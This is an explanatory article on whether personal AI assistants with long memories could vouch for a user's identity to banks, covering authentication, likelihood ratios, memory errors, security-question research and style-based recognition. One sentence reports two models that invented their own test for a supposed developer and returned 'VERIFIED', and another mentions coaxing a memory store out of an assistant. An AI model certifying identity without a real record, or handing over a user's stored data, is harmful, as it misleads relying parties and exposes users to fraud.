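# Should Personal AI Assistants with Long Memories Vouch for Their Users' Identity?

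## What it means for an assistant to vouch for its user

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that converses with one person and keeps a record of what it learns about them. After a few years, that record can describe the person's work, health, family and habits more fully than the files of a bank or a government office. To vouch for its user, the assistant would tell a third party who the user is, relying on what it remembers. A vouch becomes an attestation when it is signed with a cryptographic key, which lets a computer check the statement's origin and detect any change to it. As of December 2026, no working service or technical standard seems to do this, though there are a few short proposals and a larger body of work on separate parts of the job, such as quizzing people about their past or recognising them by how they write.

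Ana, a hypothetical user, is abroad and has lost her phone and passport. Her bank has locked her out, and it normally restores access by sending a code to the phone or scanning the passport. She still has an AI assistant with three years of her conversations, including ones about a flat she nearly bought, her father's illness and whether to change jobs. She asks the bank to accept the assistant's statement that she is Ana. In digital identity terms, the bank is the relying party, the organisation that has to decide whether to believe the statement. The company that runs the assistant is the provider. It usually holds the memory store, meaning the saved conversations, notes and summaries that the assistant consults. The bank also has to consider that whoever picked up Ana's phone may be telling it the same story.

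"Proving who you are" can mean identity proofing or authentication. Identity proofing establishes which legal person someone is, and usually happens once, at enrolment. Authentication checks that the person present now is the one who enrolled. The *Glossary* published with the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties authentication to authenticators, such as passwords or security keys, which the person controls and the institution has already linked to the account. Ana went through identity proofing when she opened her account, and losing a passport does not undo that. But she has lost her authenticators, so she is asking for account recovery, which requires the bank to connect the person now writing to it with a customer it already has on file.

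Any check that makes this connection will sometimes fail. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it turns away. NIST defines its *false accept rate (FAR)* and *false reject rate* by attempts instead of people, which matters when an impostor can try again. At a false accept rate of 0.1% per attempt, an impostor with ten independent attempts gets in about 1% of the time.

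The likelihood ratio for a pass is the share of genuine users who pass divided by the share of impostors who pass. A value of 1 means that passing is no evidence of identity. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) had a language model write security questions from a document about the user and judge the replies by meaning, so that a paraphrase could count as correct. The system accepted 99.5% of valid but inexact answers, with a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. As an example, with these rates a pass is 0.995 ÷ 0.001 = 995 times more likely from the genuine user than from an impostor, and a failure is 0.999 ÷ 0.005, or about 200, times more likely from an impostor. The bank multiplies its prior odds by the ratio. If one in five callers with Ana's story is a fraud, the odds that she is genuine are 4 to 1 before the test and 4 × 995 = 3,980 to 1 after she passes.

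The experiment tested the grading of answers, which is only one part of a vouch, and its 0.1% figure applies to people who answer wrongly. A thief who has read the document answers correctly and passes as often as Ana does, so the likelihood ratio against him is 1. Each likelihood ratio holds for a particular kind of impostor, and a bank that receives one needs to know which kind.

### How an assistant remembers

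OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. Saved memories came first, in April 2024. These were short notes that the model wrote during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. From April 2025, the assistant could also draw on past chats outside those notes, using a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. This process goes through the chat history and picks out what seems useful. The 2026 version relies on it much more and keeps a running summary of the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may also consult uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

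In these designs, the model stays the same for every user. Software searches the store for passages relevant to the user's message and gives the model both the passages and the message. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (Lee, 2024), an early survey, lists this kind of retrieval alongside several alternatives, including MemoryBank, a module that draws on the Ebbinghaus forgetting curve, the classic account of how human memories fade. Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on one person's text, which stores what the model learns in its numerical weights. If a bank or a court then asked for the source of a remembered fact, there would be no dated entry to show.

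All these methods lose some information. OpenAI's help page warns that "Memory does not retain every detail from every conversation", and a second page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, advises people to explicitly save anything they always want remembered. In the company's own tests, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. About one recall test in six still failed. If Ana's assistant quizzes her about the flat she nearly bought, it may have the price wrong and count her correct answer against her.

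Memory also changes after the event. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, when the trip ends, a note that the user went there in July 2026. This helps the assistant stop recommending restaurants in Singapore, but it is less welcome when the assistant has to vouch for the user, because a trip the user cancelled without mentioning it could presumably be recorded as taken. The original chats survive unless the user deletes them, so a careful design would use those instead of the summary.

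Some of what the store holds never came from the user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how AI companions and assistants are configured, found that some systems record only what the user said, while others also record their own conclusions. One of them, GAIA, accepts only the user's statements as evidence, so the assistant's guesses aren't stored as facts. That rule would suit vouching well. *Significant Other AI* (2025), by contrast, finds profiles and retrieval too unstable for a long relationship and calls for a memory that arranges life events into a coherent autobiography. Such a store might make for a better companion, but much of its coherence would be the model's own work, and a bank would have trouble separating Ana's life from the model's editing.

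### What the assistant could state

How much of this matters depends on what the third party wants to know. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of AI agents, notes that a pseudonymous human may have enough authority for one purpose, while a regulated transaction may require strong identity. Third parties could ask Ana's assistant for at least six different statements.

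| Statement | What memory contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| This is the same person as before (a continuity claim) | Most of the evidence | An earlier link between the assistant's account and the relying party's |
| The user is a human | Some evidence about the past | A check on who or what is typing now |
| The user is over a certain age | Remarks that suggest an age | A document, wherever the answer has to be reliable |
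| The user is a named legal person | The name that the user gave | Identity proofing |
| The user approved an act | Whether the act fits past habits | The user's own confirmation, at the time |
| The user said or did something on a given date | The original messages, if they survive | Evidence of who typed them and that nobody has altered them |

Memory best supports the continuity claim, which is enough for many purposes. A forum can return an old account to its owner without learning her name. NIST's glossary includes a similar concept, the pseudonymous identifier, which is a meaningless label that lets a relying party connect several visits by one person. Ana's bank also has to know that the person her assistant recognizes is its customer. Otherwise, a thief could spend three years talking to his own assistant under the name Ana, and that assistant could correctly confirm that he was the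 person it had always dealt with. Ana would therefore have had to register her assistant with the bank before she travelled.

The same thief shows why an assistant's memory cannot establish a legal name. According to its help page, ChatGPT can remember a name that the user provides and may use the name on the account, but the page describes no check on either. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe identity proofing as starting from evidence that the applicant supplies. Under the glossary's definition, this evidence must support the findings that it is authentic and accurate and that the applicant is its true owner. Whatever Ana has told her assistant about her name is what NIST calls a claimed identity. If she once uploaded a scan of her passport, the assistant could pass the scan on, but the evidence for her name would then be the passport rather than the assistant's memory.

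The evidence about age is mixed. Remarks about a mortgage or a twentieth wedding anniversary point to an adult, and Ana had no reason to invent them. But a fifteen-year-old who wants to get past an age limit does have a reason to invent such remarks, and can do so easily. The only fact a user can't fake in conversation is how long the account has been open, and three years of use doesn't show that someone is old enough to buy alcohol. Three years of untidy conversation is decent evidence that a human was there for most of it, but it doesn't show whether Ana has since handed her account to an automated agent.

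A person approves a payment at a particular moment, so no amount of remembered history can replace her approval. The assistant may remember that Ana pays her rent on the first of the month, which makes a rent payment plausible, but she may have decided to withhold it this time. A payment needs a step comparable to what NIST's glossary calls authentication intent, in which the user has to do something, such as press a button, so that malware cannot log in on her behalf without her knowledge.

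A statement about what Ana said on a past date must be based on the original messages, because the summary is useless for this. Even those messages show only that someone typed certain words into her account.

### The bootstrapping problem

Before the assistant can vouch for Ana, it has to know that it is talking to her, which is itself difficult.

Suppose first that she logs in to her assistant from a hotel computer, with a password and a second code from a card in her suitcase. The provider has then already authenticated her, and it could report this to the bank without using the assistant's memory, in the way that many websites let people sign in with an account from another company. (NIST calls such a report an assertion.) Memory adds only a second check. That check has some value because a login shows control of an account, and people other than the owner sometimes gain that control.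 One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Potential privacy issue in personalized AI*, that the assistant will keep talking to whoever is using the account, even a person who says he is not its owner. An assistant that noticed the change of person would catch something that a password cannot. But the two checks are not independent, because anyone already in the account can ask the assistant about its owner before taking the test.

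Now suppose Ana cannot log in, because her passwords and the app that generates her codes were on the phone. The assistant has to recognise her from conversation alone. To do that, it must consult her memory store for whoever has typed her e-mail address, which could be anyone. Designers of portable memory have taken the opposite approach. *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, by Shah, South and colleagues, proposes a store of preferences that the user owns and any assistant can consult. Strong authentication is one of its core principles, which implies that people prove who they are before an assistant can consult the store.

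A vouch is also no more secure than the provider's account recovery procedure. If a link sent to Ana's e-mail is enough to reset her assistant password, then whoever controls the e-mail controls the vouch, and the bank gets no more assurance from it than from e-mailing her a link itself.

Vouching is more promising when Ana remembers her password but has lost whatever produced the second code. The assistant's recognition of her from memory could then replace the missing factor, while her password would still supply part of the proof. Nearly the same problem led security researchers to study vouching twenty years ago, with human colleagues doing the recognising.

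### Somebody you know

Security engineers traditionally sort authenticators into something you know, something you have and something you are. *Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006) added somebody you know. The researchers worked with SecurID, a hardware token that shows a new number every sixty seconds. The user types in this number with a PIN. Employees kept losing or forgetting their tokens, and calls to the help desk were expensive and open to trickery. So the researchers built a prototype in which a colleague, called the helper, could stand in for the missing token.

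An administrator first decides who may vouch for whom. Each helper must explicitly accept the responsibility, which Brainard and colleagues consider central to accountability. The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The person without a token, the asker, contacts a helper by telephone or in person.
2. The helper makes sure of who is asking, by voice or face and, if in doubt, with questions.
3. The helper logs in to the server with his own token and PIN.
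4. He names the asker. The server checks that he may vouch for her and issues a short vouchcode, with about a million possible values in the prototype.
5. He gives her the code by word of mouth or on paper.
6. She enters her username, the vouchcode and her own PIN.
7. The server checks both, and accepts them only within a short window, for example three minutes.
8. She chooses a temporary password, which expires after a day or two and works only together with the PIN.
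9. The server logs the event and notifies both of them.

The PIN makes this tolerable. If an attacker has a small chance ε of producing the asker's PIN and a small chance δ of producing the token's number, he can get through an ordinary login with a probability of at most εδ. A dishonest helper can obtain a vouchcode whenever he likes, so only the PIN protects against him, and his chance of success is at most ε. If the helper's word were sufficient by itself, there would be no protection against him. For the same reason, Ana's bank should keep asking for something besides the vouch.

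Human vouching works to a degree. In *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, Schechter, Egelman and Reeder built a system in which people named trustees in advance to confirm their identity later. Seventeen of the nineteen participants who called their trustees regained access. Attacks by e-mail mostly failed, but phone calls tailored to the victim were harder to stop.

When software takes the helper's place, the first problem arises at step 2. Brainard and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the helper recognises the asker with a probability of at least 1 − μ, where μ is small, and their security argument depends on this. The assumption is fair for colleagues who know each other's voices, but μ is unknown for a program reading typed text. The 2006 rules prohibit vouching for people who make contact by e-mail, unless something else confirms the sender, because anyone can write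 an e-mail in Ana's name. The researchers were adding a menu on which the helper states how the asker got in touch, and choosing "E-mail" or "Other" ends the transaction. These rules would turn most assistants away, because a chat window on a borrowed computer is much more like an e-mail than a familiar voice.

Step 3 is easier to carry over. The assistant needs credentials separate from Ana's, and engineers know how to provide them. *SoulAuth* (2026), for instance, is an identity system that registers humans and long-lived AI systems as distinct subjects, each with its own credentials. It authenticates the AI but does not specify what the AI may say about a person.

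The rest of the protocol depends on facts about employees that do not hold for programs. A helper in an office knows a handful of colleagues and answers to an employer for his mistakes. An assistant serves everyone who has an account, so a trick that fools it once may work against many users. The provider has to be accountable for the assistant's mistakes because nobody else can be. Brainard and colleagues also worried about "lazy vouching", in which people stop carrying their tokens because a friendly colleague is always available, and everyone stops paying attention. They counted on the nuisance of filling in forms to discourage it, but an assistant that vouches in a second, at any hour, removes that nuisance. Step 9 is also weak in Ana's case because the notice that somebody has vouched for her would probably arrive on the phone she has lost.

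### A model of one person

A colleague who has worked with Ana for years has a sense of how she thinks that a list of saved notes can't provide. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025), an essay revised in June 2026, gives the fullest description of an assistant that might have that sense. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, finds the memory of ordinary chatbots "laughably simplistic" and proposes a separate model for each user, trained continuously on everything available, including e-mails, chat logs and past sessions. Through a technique called dynamic evaluation, the model adjusts its weights as new text arrives, so that a correction should stay learned. Several such models run side by side, and their disagreement shows where the system is unsure and ought to ask its user a question. An append-only log keeps every interaction in chronological order. Such a log would be far better evidence of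 what Ana said on a given date than a summary that the assistant keeps rewriting.

Gwern wants the model to emulate its user's values and preferences, and defines personal identity by these rather than by autobiographical memories. If that is right, an assistant ought to recognise Ana by how she weighs things up, and a thief who had memorised her diary would gain little from it. Language models also assign a probability to any passage of text, so one could compare a message's probability under Ana's personal model with its probability under a model of people in general. This would give a likelihood ratio for authorship, but its quality would be unknown until somebody tested it on impostors trying to sound like her.

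The essay proposes a guardian angel that screens what reaches the user for fraud and manipulation, but it does not propose that the angel vouch for the user. Gwern describes a great-aunt who no longer trusts herself with phone calls and has her daughter vet them, and imagines software in the daughter's role. The angel would be an awkward witness because it is designed to make user and assistant as nearly one as possible, whereas a bank wants whoever vouches for a customer to be somewhat independent of that customer. A model that writes as Ana could also write to the bank as Ana, and Lee warned in 2024 that detailed digital twins raise the risk of impersonation. The angel is also still a plan, for a service that would run on sealed servers and cost more than $1,000 a month. In the summer of 2026 Gwern was exploring a first prototype, which would train on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing.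 The essay reports no results from it.

Direct proposals for vouching are even rarer. The closest is Jeremy Wright's essay *KNOWN-AI*, which would make an AI's profile of how a person thinks into a fourth authentication factor. An article in the credit-union magazine CU Management describes a phone that confirms its owner's identity and sends the vendor a token, aided by on-device AI with a record of where the owner has been. Both proposals are only sketches. Most related work concerns the memory itself. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) argues for personal memory that people can carry from one assistant to another and share selectively. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), is closer to the case of Ana's bank. It argues that personal data stores should be able to prove to a lender that their contents are complete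 and accurate. A bank that received a vouch for Ana would want that proof too, but even a perfectly accurate file about her would not show who was typing.

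## Testing the user on shared memories

The most direct way to find out who is typing is to ask for something only Ana should know. Her assistant remembers the flat she nearly bought, so it could ask which street the flat was on, compare the reply with its notes, and continue with other memories until it has enough right answers. Banks and websites asked customers about first pets and mothers' maiden names for years, with results so poor that NIST no longer accepts such questions as authenticators. An assistant could ask better questions because it has thousands of small facts to choose from, few of them in any public record, and it doesn't have to ask about the same ones twice.

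### A quiz written from a file

Chan and Chan's system is the closest thing to such a quiz, although it draws on a document the institution holds, such as personal details or a purchase record, rather than on conversations.

1. The software fetches the user's profile document and cuts it into equal segments.
2. A language model writes the same number of questions for each segment, with a reference answer to each.
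3. The user replies in her own words.
4. The model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer.
5. The software also turns the reply and the reference answer into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculates their cosine similarity.
6. The model's verdict and the similarity score together decide whether the user has passed the question.
7. The software counts the passes and compares the total with a pass mark. A user who falls short gets a fresh set of questions, up to a maximum number of attempts.

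The segments are there because language models focus on the beginning and end of a text. Chan and Chan had ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 write twenty questions about each of three documents, and both wrote too few about the middle. An impostor who knew about this bias would have less to research.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b ÷ (|a||b|), and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Chan and Chan let the institution running the system choose the threshold for accepting an answer. A threshold of 1 accepts only exact matches, so it lets no wrong answers through. A lower threshold accepts paraphrases but also some errors, and Chan and Chan suggest asking extra questions to compensate. The score is poorly suited to checking facts, because "in March" and "in May" are close in meaning even when only one is correct.

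To get their figures of 99.5% and 0.1%, the researchers prepared 1,000 questions with answers, such as "Which MTR station did you exit most recently?" and "Admiralty". They then wrote incorrect answers, as well as correct but inexact ones made by adding or removing words without changing the meaning. Llama-3.3-70B judged these against the originals in three runs, and the researchers averaged the results.

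No people took the quiz. A reworded copy of the right answer stood in for the genuine user, and a wrong answer written in advance stood in for the impostor. The questions came from a prepared list, so the test did not cover questions a model would write from a user's file. A thousand items are enough to measure how well a model marks answers, but they don't show how often a real customer, or her husband, would remember the station.

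The strength of the evidence from a correct answer depends almost entirely on how likely the user and a stranger are to know or guess it. Suppose, for illustration, that Ana answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 and a stranger does so with probability 0.2. With Chan and Chan's error rates, the system marks Ana right with probability 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.896, and the stranger with probability 0.2 × 0.995 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.200. The likelihood ratio for one answer marked correct is therefore about 4.5, compared with 995 when calculated from the marking rates alone. A flawless marker would also give 4.5.

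Good marking still helps some users. Chan and Chan had in mind older people and people with memory problems, whom exact-match systems lock out over a misplaced character. Their system would accept an inexact answer such as "the Admiralty stop", but it couldn't help someone who has forgotten the journey.

The reference answers also have to come from a real record. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), two models that had no record to check wrote their own test for a supposed member of their development team, accepted the answers and returned "VERIFIED".

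### What users forget and other people know

Research on older security questions provides numbers that Chan and Chan's test lacks. *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) studied the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for resetting webmail passwords. Participants answered the questions, and then people who knew them tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers. People they did trust guessed 28%, according to Memex's *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, which says the study had 130 participants. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from the acquaintances of only 32 webmail users, as Science 2.0 reported.

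The participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. Harder questions did not solve the problem. In a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Study*, the researchers observed that people seldom choose questions whose answers are hard to guess, and that those who do are less likely to remember the answers.

Google's data showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) analysed real users' answers to security questions. The slides for their talk list hundreds of millions of answers and about 11 million attempts to recover an account. Some 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answer when they needed it, while more than 80% succeeded with a code sent by text message.

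*New Research*, Bursztein and Caron's 2015 public summary for Google, reports that easy security questions are weak. An attacker with one guess had a 19.7% chance of naming an English speaker's favourite food (pizza). Frequent flyer numbers should be much harder to guess, but only 9% of users could give theirs. Some users had given false answers for security, but many chose the same ones, which made them easier to guess. Users also forgot their answers over time. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* gives the success rate for favourite food as 74% after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year.

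Bursztein and Caron also estimated what would happen if Google asked two questions at once, which it never did. Users recalled their city of birth 79% of the time and their father's middle name 74% of the time. An attacker with ten guesses had a 6.9% chance of guessing the city and a 14.6% chance of guessing the name. They estimated that users would answer both correctly 59% of the time and the attacker 1% of the time. These figures are the products of the separate rates, so they assume the two answers are independent. A pass would have a respectable likelihood ratio of 59, but two in five genuine users would fail. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that secret questions that are both secure and memorable are nearly impossible to find, and that the method is useful only in combination with other signals.

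An assistant avoids some of these problems. Ana never has to choose her questions or invent answers, and a question about the street where she nearly bought a flat has no popular answer, like "pizza", for an attacker to guess. But her friends and family are a greater threat than an attacker with a list of popular answers, because they were there for much of what she would remember best.

### Questions about yesterday

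Two groups of researchers tried to get round this by using facts too recent and minor for other people to know. Das, Hayashi and Hong, in *Exploring Capturable Everyday Memory for Autobiographical Authentication* (2013), built an app that asked the phone's owner about the past day, such as whom they had called, where they were at a certain time and which website they had visited. For two weeks, 24 people answered at least five questions a day, either by choosing from ten options or by typing the answer (or, for places, marking a map). They got 1,381 of 2,167 right, or 64%, and another 8% were near misses. Each question took 22 seconds on average.

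People answered questions about calls, messages and places better than questions about apps and websites. They did worse when the correct answer was unusual for them. Das and colleagues suspect that people were often working out the answer instead of remembering it. For example, you may not remember texting anyone at 4:53 in the afternoon, but guess that it was John because you usually text him. If that is right, anyone who knows that you usually text John could make the same guess.

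Users answered 64% of the questions correctly, so a rule that demands perfect answers would not work. Das and colleagues instead looked at the pattern of mistakes. Someone who answers well about phone calls and badly about apps tends to keep doing so, and an impostor would have to reproduce both the knowledge and the gaps. Their score is the product of two parts. The first compares the probability of the observed right and wrong answers under the user's past record with their probability under a model of an impostor, much as a likelihood ratio does. The second is the share of questions that the person got right or wrong as expected. Without it, an impostor could score well merely by behaving unlike the impostor in the model.

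Das and colleagues had no human impostors, so they simulated five. After five questions, real users typically scored around 70 out of 100. A random guesser scored about 15 or less, as did a friend who knew the user's usual answers but not which one was correct. An impostor who also knew how often each answer came up, and how people in general tend to err, reached 25 to 30. A thief with the whole log answered everything correctly and often outscored the user. The system could catch him if it accounted for this kind of attack, because real users don't answer that accurately. But a thief who had the log and made a plausible number of mistakes was sometimes indistinguishable from the user. Guarding against him lowered the real user's score after five questions to about 45.

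Alina Hang and her colleagues in Munich used real impostors. *Exploiting Autobiographical Memory for Fallback Authentication on Smartphones* (Hang, 2016) reports two studies. In the first, software logged the phone activity of 19 people for four weeks. Each owner then came to the laboratory with a partner, friend or acquaintance, and both answered questions about the owner's calls, texts, apps, music and photos. Every question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The owners got 73.7% right and the people they brought got 51.3%. Owners answered 87.3% of the questions about yesterday correctly, against 62.3% for last month, while the impostors stayed at about 50% throughout.

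For the second study, Hang dropped the questions about music and about last month, and added one about newly installed or updated apps. Eleven owners each brought a close companion and an acquaintance. The owners got 87.9% of the answers right, the close companions 54.6% and the acquaintances 43.5%. The question about apps separated the groups best, with owners getting 90.9% right, close companions 40.9% and acquaintances 31.8%.

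*I know what you did last week! Do you?* (2015), Hang, De Luca and Hussmann's paper on this work, reports an accuracy of 95.5% to 100% for a quiz of three questions. There is strong reason to doubt these figures. According to the dissertation, the researchers calculated the accuracy of all 16,383 possible combinations of their fourteen questions and picked the best ones. With only eleven owners, some combination was bound to look excellent, and nobody tested the chosen combinations on new people.

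Hang, De Luca and colleagues got better results with questions about places. In *Where Have You Been?*, people answered by marking a spot on a map. Six months later, most could still find it to within 30 metres, while likely impostors guessed badly. But these people had deliberately set up their questions and answers in advance. Their answers were a sort of password, and Ana could set one up with her bank without involving an assistant.

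None of these experiments tested vouching, and nobody seems to have quizzed people, or those close to them, on what they once told an AI. It could go better than the phone studies. Ana may have told her assistant things that she has told no one else, whereas the person at the other end of a phone call always knows about it. (In Hang's first study, one impostor was herself the answer to "Whom did you call yesterday?")

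### Four out of five

This example uses invented probabilities to show how useful such a quiz could be to Ana's bank. The assistant asks five questions, and passing requires at least four correct answers. If someone gets each question right with probability p, and the answers are independent, the chance of passing is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Who answers | Chance per question | Chance of passing | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
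|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 91.9% | – |
| A stranger | 0.2 | 0.7% | about 137 |
| Ana's partner | 0.7 | 52.8% | 1.7 |
| Someone who has copied the memory store | as Ana | 91.9% | 1 |

Suppose again that one in five callers with Ana's story is a fraud, so the odds start at 4 to 1 in her favour. If all the frauds are strangers, a pass raises the odds to about 550 to 1. If they are all partners, a pass raises the odds to only 7 to 1, and one in eight of the people who pass is an impostor. Even if only one impostor in ten is a partner and the rest are strangers, the overall likelihood ratio is only about 16, because nearly all the impostors who pass are partners.

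The last row covers anyone with a copy of the store, whether he got it through malware or by coaxing it out of the assistant. He can pass every time, which is very slightly more often than Ana does, or match her pass rate by making an occasional deliberate mistake.

The assumption that a partner is right 70% of the time may be too pessimistic. Under the same rule of four out of five, the averages in Hang's second study would give a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 against somebody close to the user and 7.6 against an acquaintance. Those questions had four options, which helps a guesser, but they were about phone trivia, which a partner may know less well than a father's illness. *Intimate Partner Threat*, on Schneier on Security, makes the wider point that partners change what it means to authenticate somebody online, and a quiz on shared life must be among the clearest cases.

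Asking more questions helps, but slowly. With twenty questions and a pass mark of seventeen, Ana passes 86.7% of the time and her partner 10.7%, a ratio of about 8. At 22 seconds a question, that takes over seven minutes. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful for a partner. If he went along to see the flat, he knows the street, the price and the state of the bathroom. Questions from separate parts of Ana's life would be more useful than several about the flat, so Chan and Chan's segments might help here, although they proposed them for a different reason.

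Retries remove much of the test's benefit. If the assistant allows three rounds of five questions, Ana almost always passes, but her partner also passes 89.5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio against him falls to 1.1. The ratio against a stranger falls from 137 to about 50. A bank that receives a vouch would have to know how many rounds the user took.

### When Ana is wrong and when the notes are

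Ana's 0.9 is high compared with the results of these experiments. Das and colleagues measured 64%, and at that rate a genuine user would answer at least four out of five questions correctly only 41% of the time.

Age may make this worse. In Das and colleagues' statistical model, a 25-year-old has a 67% chance of answering a typical question correctly, and by the same formula a 43-year-old has about a 50% chance. The study had only 24 participants, the oldest of them 43, so it provides little evidence about middle-aged people and none about old people. In a separate online survey, older respondents rated their memories as clearer, which suggests that people do not notice the decline.

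Illness and injury matter more, because the same accident often leaves people without their belongings and unable to think clearly. If a concussion or a strong painkiller cuts Ana's chance on each question to 0.6, she passes 34% of the time, while her partner, sitting by the hospital bed, still passes 53% of the time. A pass is then more likely to come from him than from her. The same is true of a user with dementia whose daughter handles everything. These are also the people who would most welcome a lenient way to recover access.

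People also misremember who said what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 participants come up with ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. So "What did you suggest to the estate agent?" is a poor question if Ana and her assistant drafted the letter together, because she may remember the letter but not which suggestions were hers.

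Zindulka and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI-edited images and videos gave people false memories. An assistant that keeps bringing up a mistaken memory might have a similar effect, though this is a guess. Ana and her assistant would then agree about something that never happened. This does no harm in a quiz, since an impostor is unlikely to share the error, but it would be serious if anyone later relied on the memory as a record of events.

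More often, Ana will be right and the notes will be wrong. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests the software that turns conversations into stored memories. It uses constructed dialogues containing about 15,000 facts that the software should record, so that researchers can see at which step an error arises. In one example, the assistant wrongly recalls that a user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. She corrects this to Linda and Joseph, but the software stores Mark. In another, a user says that her health has worsened to poor, but the record still lists it as good. Chen and colleagues found that existing systems make and accumulate such errors while extracting and updating memories, and that the errors then carry over into the systems' answers.

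Some stored facts have no basis at all. *RGMem* (2025), a design for agent memory, describes a case in which a user plans a summer trip to London, with the British Museum, a musical and afternoon tea. The model records all this correctly but adds that the user wants a romantic weekend in Paris. RGMem filters out the invented fact when it builds a general profile from many details. But a quiz needs the details, so it would have to draw on the layer that still contains the Paris error.

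If one reference answer in six is wrong, Ana's chance of getting credit for a question falls from 90% to 75%, and her chance of passing the test falls from 92% to 63%. The errors don't affect a thief who has a copy of the assistant's notes, because he gives the same wrong answers that the notes contain.

Signing the memory store would not help with this. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that cryptography can keep an archive intact while the archive still mixes up the person's own statements with the model's earlier output. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes catching contradictions before they enter the store, where they can compound. A simpler precaution for a quiz is to base each question on a message that Ana typed herself and check her answer against it. If the assistant finds two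 conflicting versions, it should drop the question.

### What a question gives away

An assistant could reasonably test whether it is talking to its user, Ana, by asking, "How much was the flat in Porto that you nearly bought?" But the question would also reveal to an impostor that she nearly bought a flat there. The assistant has to ask before it knows who is answering, so even an impostor who fails learns something about her. Three rounds of five questions could give an impostor up to fifteen facts, some of which he could use the same day to impersonate her on the phone to her bank.

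Multiple-choice questions disclose more than open ones. Hang's software took its wrong options from the owner's real data too, so a question about one phone call displayed the names of several contacts. After the first study, one pair joked that they had just broken up, but added that "your study could destroy relationships" because it revealed the information that people want to protect. Hang blurred the photos for the second study, and the owners were still uncomfortable. Vague questions, such as "Name a city you have thought of moving to", also disclose less, but their answers are easier to guess.

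A carefully designed assistant would at least not reveal which answers were right, because an impostor could reuse his correct guesses in the next attempt. Das and colleagues told their participants nothing about their answers until the study was over, and an assistant could likewise report only the final result. It should also retire a question once somebody has answered it, since someone may have watched Ana type her reply on a hotel computer. Ana also needs some way to tell the real quiz from a fake one, because a fraudster could imitate her assistant, ask her the same kind of questions, and collect her answers.

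The subject of the questions also matters. The secrets that Ana has told only her assistant are the best protection against her partner, but they are also what she would least like to see on a screen in front of him. Hang's results suggest asking about more mundane things. Most of her participants considered questions about apps personal but not too private, and the one about newly installed apps was also the best at telling owners from the people close to them. For an assistant, the equivalent might be the recipe that Ana asked it to halve on Tuesday or the spreadsheet formula it corrected. Her partner probably never heard about either, and neither would embarrass her. She will have forgotten both within weeks, so the assistant would have to ask about the last few days. But if the thief has her phone unlocked, he can find those conversations at the top of the list.

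## Recognising the user by writing style and habits

A thief with Ana's unlocked phone can look up any fact in it, but he still has to write the answers himself. Ana has habits of phrasing, punctuation and thought that she never chose to keep secret and could hardly list. If her assistant could recognise these habits, what the thief had read would matter less. Jeremy Wright's *KNOWN-AI* starts from the hope that an assistant can do this. His friend Elena had texted him that someone had hacked her phone and she needed help.

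Wright saw no point in testing Elena on facts, because she is bad at dates and a scammer holding her phone would have had twenty years of messages to search. Instead, he asked, "How did I come across to you in our early days?" He judged the reply by its manner, including what she mentioned first and what she softened, and was satisfied that it was her. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, because no impostor tried to answer the same question.

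### From a manner of answering to a key

Wright wants software to do what he did with Elena. His fourth authentication factor, "something you've become", would unlock an encrypted vault of personal data. His design has five steps.

1. During the first sessions, the system records how the user responds, such as how she reaches decisions and deals with unfamiliar situations.
2. A fuzzy extractor, a method that derives a stable key from inputs that vary slightly, turns this pattern into a cryptographic value. The system stores the value and discards the raw data.
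3. When the user wants to open the vault, the system presents a situation that she has not seen before.
4. The extractor processes her replies. If they are close enough to the enrolled pattern, it produces the key.
5. All this happens on the user's device. The company receives only a cryptographic assertion that the person who enrolled is present.

The extractor is needed because a person's writing varies from one sample to the next, and in ordinary cryptography one wrong character in a password gives a completely different key.

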